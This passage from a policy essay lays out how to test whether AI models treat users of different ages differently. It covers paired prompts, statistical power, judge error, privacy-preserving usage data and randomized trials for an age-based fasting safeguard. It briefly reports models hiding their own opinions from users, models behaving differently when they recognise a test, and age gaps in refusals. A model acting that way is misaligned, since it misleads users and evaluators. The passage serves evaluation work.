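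Researchers could calculate the same figures for users of different ages. Suppose a model's view is that a student should stay at university. With a twenty-year-old, it scores 3 when the student wants to stay and 1 when the student wants to leave, so its influence is 2. With a forty-year-old, it scores 3 and −2, so its influence is 0.5. The model pushes the younger student toward its view four times as hard, even though both students may get a friendly and complete answer.

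To compare a model's answers across ages, researchers should first record which option it chooses when no age is given, then record its choice at each age. If the choice changes, they should examine the reasons before calling the difference paternalism. The model might rate leaving university as a better idea at forty than at twenty, perhaps because the older student has a family to support.

Pradhan and colleagues also found that 85 percent of replies criticizing only the user's side didn't disclose that the model had an opinion of its own. The disclosure rate for such replies was 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1 percent for Grok 4.6, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

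The fasting rule requires the assistant to say when age has changed an answer. To check this, one group of judges could mark which answers mention age as a reason. A separate group could compare the answers given to users aged twenty and forty without seeing the ages. If the answers differ consistently but the assistant rarely mentions age, it is breaking this requirement.

### How many answers are enough?

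Suppose an assistant refuses 5 percent of requests from forty-year-olds and 8 percent of the same requests from twenty-year-olds. The gap is small enough that a short test could easily miss it. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. The number of independent answers they need in each age group is then

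*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the answers vary by chance. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of answers needed, because the gap is squared.

Researchers would need to test many different requests, because repeating one prompt 1,055 times would show only how the model handles that prompt. If they repeat each request five times, and the repeats have a correlation of 0.5, five answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. They would then need 633 different requests per age group, for a total of 3,165 answers in each group. Yousefi and colleagues avoided overstating their evidence by averaging the five repeats before running their statistical tests.

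Sending the same requests as a twenty-year-old and as a forty-year-old reduces the number of requests needed, because the assistant is more likely to refuse some requests whoever sends them. Suppose it refuses 4 percent of requests at both ages, another 4 percent only at twenty and 1 percent only at forty. The totals are still 8 percent at twenty and 5 percent at forty, but a test that compares the two responses to each request needs only about 430 requests, each sent once at each age.

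Mistakes by the judges further increase the number of answers needed. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' benchmark, the AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. If a judge correctly identified 90 percent of refusals and 90 percent of other answers, the refusal rates of 5 and 8 percent would appear as 14 and 16.4 percent. Researchers would then need about 3,500 independent answers per group instead of 1,055. For a measure as subjective as condescension, better judges may help more than extra prompts.

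Testing five measures in five subjects means 25 comparisons, so even a perfectly fair assistant would probably look unfair on one or two of them by chance. Researchers could choose a few main comparisons in advance, or use a stricter standard for all 25, which would roughly double the sample needed, to about 2,080 per group.

The rule also says that age should *not* matter outside fasting, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If the assistant refused 5 percent of 1,055 independent requests at each age, the margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. The researchers could rule out a gap of more than two points, but not a one-point gap.

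A university could run this test without the developer's help. Sending 650 requests in nine versions, five times each, produces 29,250 answers, fewer than the number of conversations in ImpactBench. The test's long conversations would add to the cost.

### What the answers can't show

A paired-prompt test can show whether an assistant asks twenty-year-olds about eating disorders, but not how the question affects them. Some may see a doctor, but others may lie or find a worse diet plan elsewhere.

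Tests with simulated users can't settle whether the rule works and is fair. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI models imitated people answering surveys. The models' average answers were close to the real averages, but the models often misrepresented how answers varied with people's characteristics, sometimes reversing the direction. An AI model playing a twenty-year-old might therefore react to the question in a way that few real twenty-year-olds would.

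Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn, and may then behave differently. A developer's own results can also conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. Both results could be correct, because the simulations are deliberately difficult and the model might do worse in rare, hard cases without visibly changing the average.

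### Learning from appeals and usage

The fasting rule lets users ask a person to review the age on their account. The developer could publish how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they succeed. Tech Policy Press's *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* raises the question of how teenagers, parents and regulators can contest a wrong classification, and adults need an answer too.

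Appeals are a poor measure of how often the developer gets users' ages wrong. If 900 of 1,000 appeals succeed, the age data could be inaccurate, or people might appeal only when they have strong proof. A thirty-year-old listed as twenty-four may never appeal, because answering one extra question is easier. The developer should also check the ages of a random sample of users who agree to be checked.

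The developer could count how many users answer the question, switch it off, abandon the conversation or send the same request in a new chat. Outsiders can't collect these figures themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists as unknown how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age. OpenAI has promised to "measure and publish" what it learns about teenagers' use, and it could do the same for young adults.

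It could release totals for large groups without publishing anyone's conversations. Adding a small random number to each total would prevent anyone from telling from the totals whether a particular person was included, and an error of ten would hardly matter in a count of 10,000.

Surveys can protect privacy in a similar way. Suppose the developer wants to know how many users lied about having had an eating disorder. Each user secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and says yes if it lands tails. About half of all users will say yes because they tossed tails. If 54 percent say yes in total, the other 4 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 8 percent of users lied. Nobody can tell for certain from a yes whether that person lied. With 10,000 responses, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

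### Trials with real users

A randomized trial can show whether the question causes a change, which usage figures can't. When users ask for an extended fasting plan, the developer could choose at random which of them get the question. The trial would include adults of all ages. Two weeks later, it would ask those who consented whether they had fasted, stopped when they felt ill, talked to a doctor or got a plan somewhere else. The trial would withhold only the question. Everyone would still receive the safety facts, and the assistant would respond to signs of danger as usual.

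Because serious harm is rare, such a trial would have to be very large. In the invented example used earlier, 0.3 percent of young adults come to serious harm and a protective step prevents 30 percent of it. Detecting that benefit would take about 49,000 young adults who are asked the question and 49,000 who aren't. A university couldn't recruit that many people who were planning long fasts, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might.

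Showing that young adults benefit more than older ones would be harder still. If the step also prevented 30 percent of the harm among older users, whose risk is 0.2 percent, it would spare 0.09 percent of younger users and 0.06 percent of older ones from harm. To detect that difference, the developer would need about 740,000 people asking for extended fasts in each of four groups, or nearly three million in total. A trial is therefore unlikely to show directly that the rule should depend on age.

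Researchers could instead measure something more common, such as the share of users who know that eating again after a long fast can be dangerous. If the question and the advice that followed raised that share from 40 to 50 percent, a trial with about 385 people per group could detect the change. But people can know about a danger and still ignore it, so the developer should also ask users what they did.

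Because the question stops on a user's twenty-sixth birthday, researchers could also compare people just before and just after that birthday, without running a trial. Carpenter and Dobkin used the same method to study the American drinking age. The comparison would require accurate birth dates, and it would show the effect at twenty-six, which may differ from the effect at nineteen.

### What should end the rule

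The developer should announce what would count as failure before it sees any results. Otherwise it could always find some measure that had improved. The limits below are judgments, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones:

| Check | Who could run it | Result | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts sent to the model | A university or independent laboratory | Refusals outside fasting are more than two points higher at twenty than at forty | Suspend the tier until the developer fixes the model |
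| The same prompts on ordinary accounts | A consumer or safety group | The assistant often changes answers because of age without saying so | Suspend the tier until the developer fixes the product |
| Appeals and usage totals | The developer, with an outside auditor | Reviews regularly take more than seven days, or most users switch the question off | Repair the appeals process, or reconsider the question |
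| Randomized trial | The developer and university researchers | Users know no more and act no more safely, or more of them turn to worse sources | End the question |
| Randomized trial, by age | The developer and university researchers | The question helps about as much at forty as at twenty | End the tier and ask everyone |

An independent group should analyze the trial data, because the developer has a commercial interest in the result. A regulator could require the developer to give that group access. Otherwise, the developer would have to agree to share the data.

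A trial could also produce an unclear result, for instance that the question might help a little or do slight harm. Under the expiry clause, the developer would then have to drop the age-based question. Users who wanted it could still switch it on, whatever their age.
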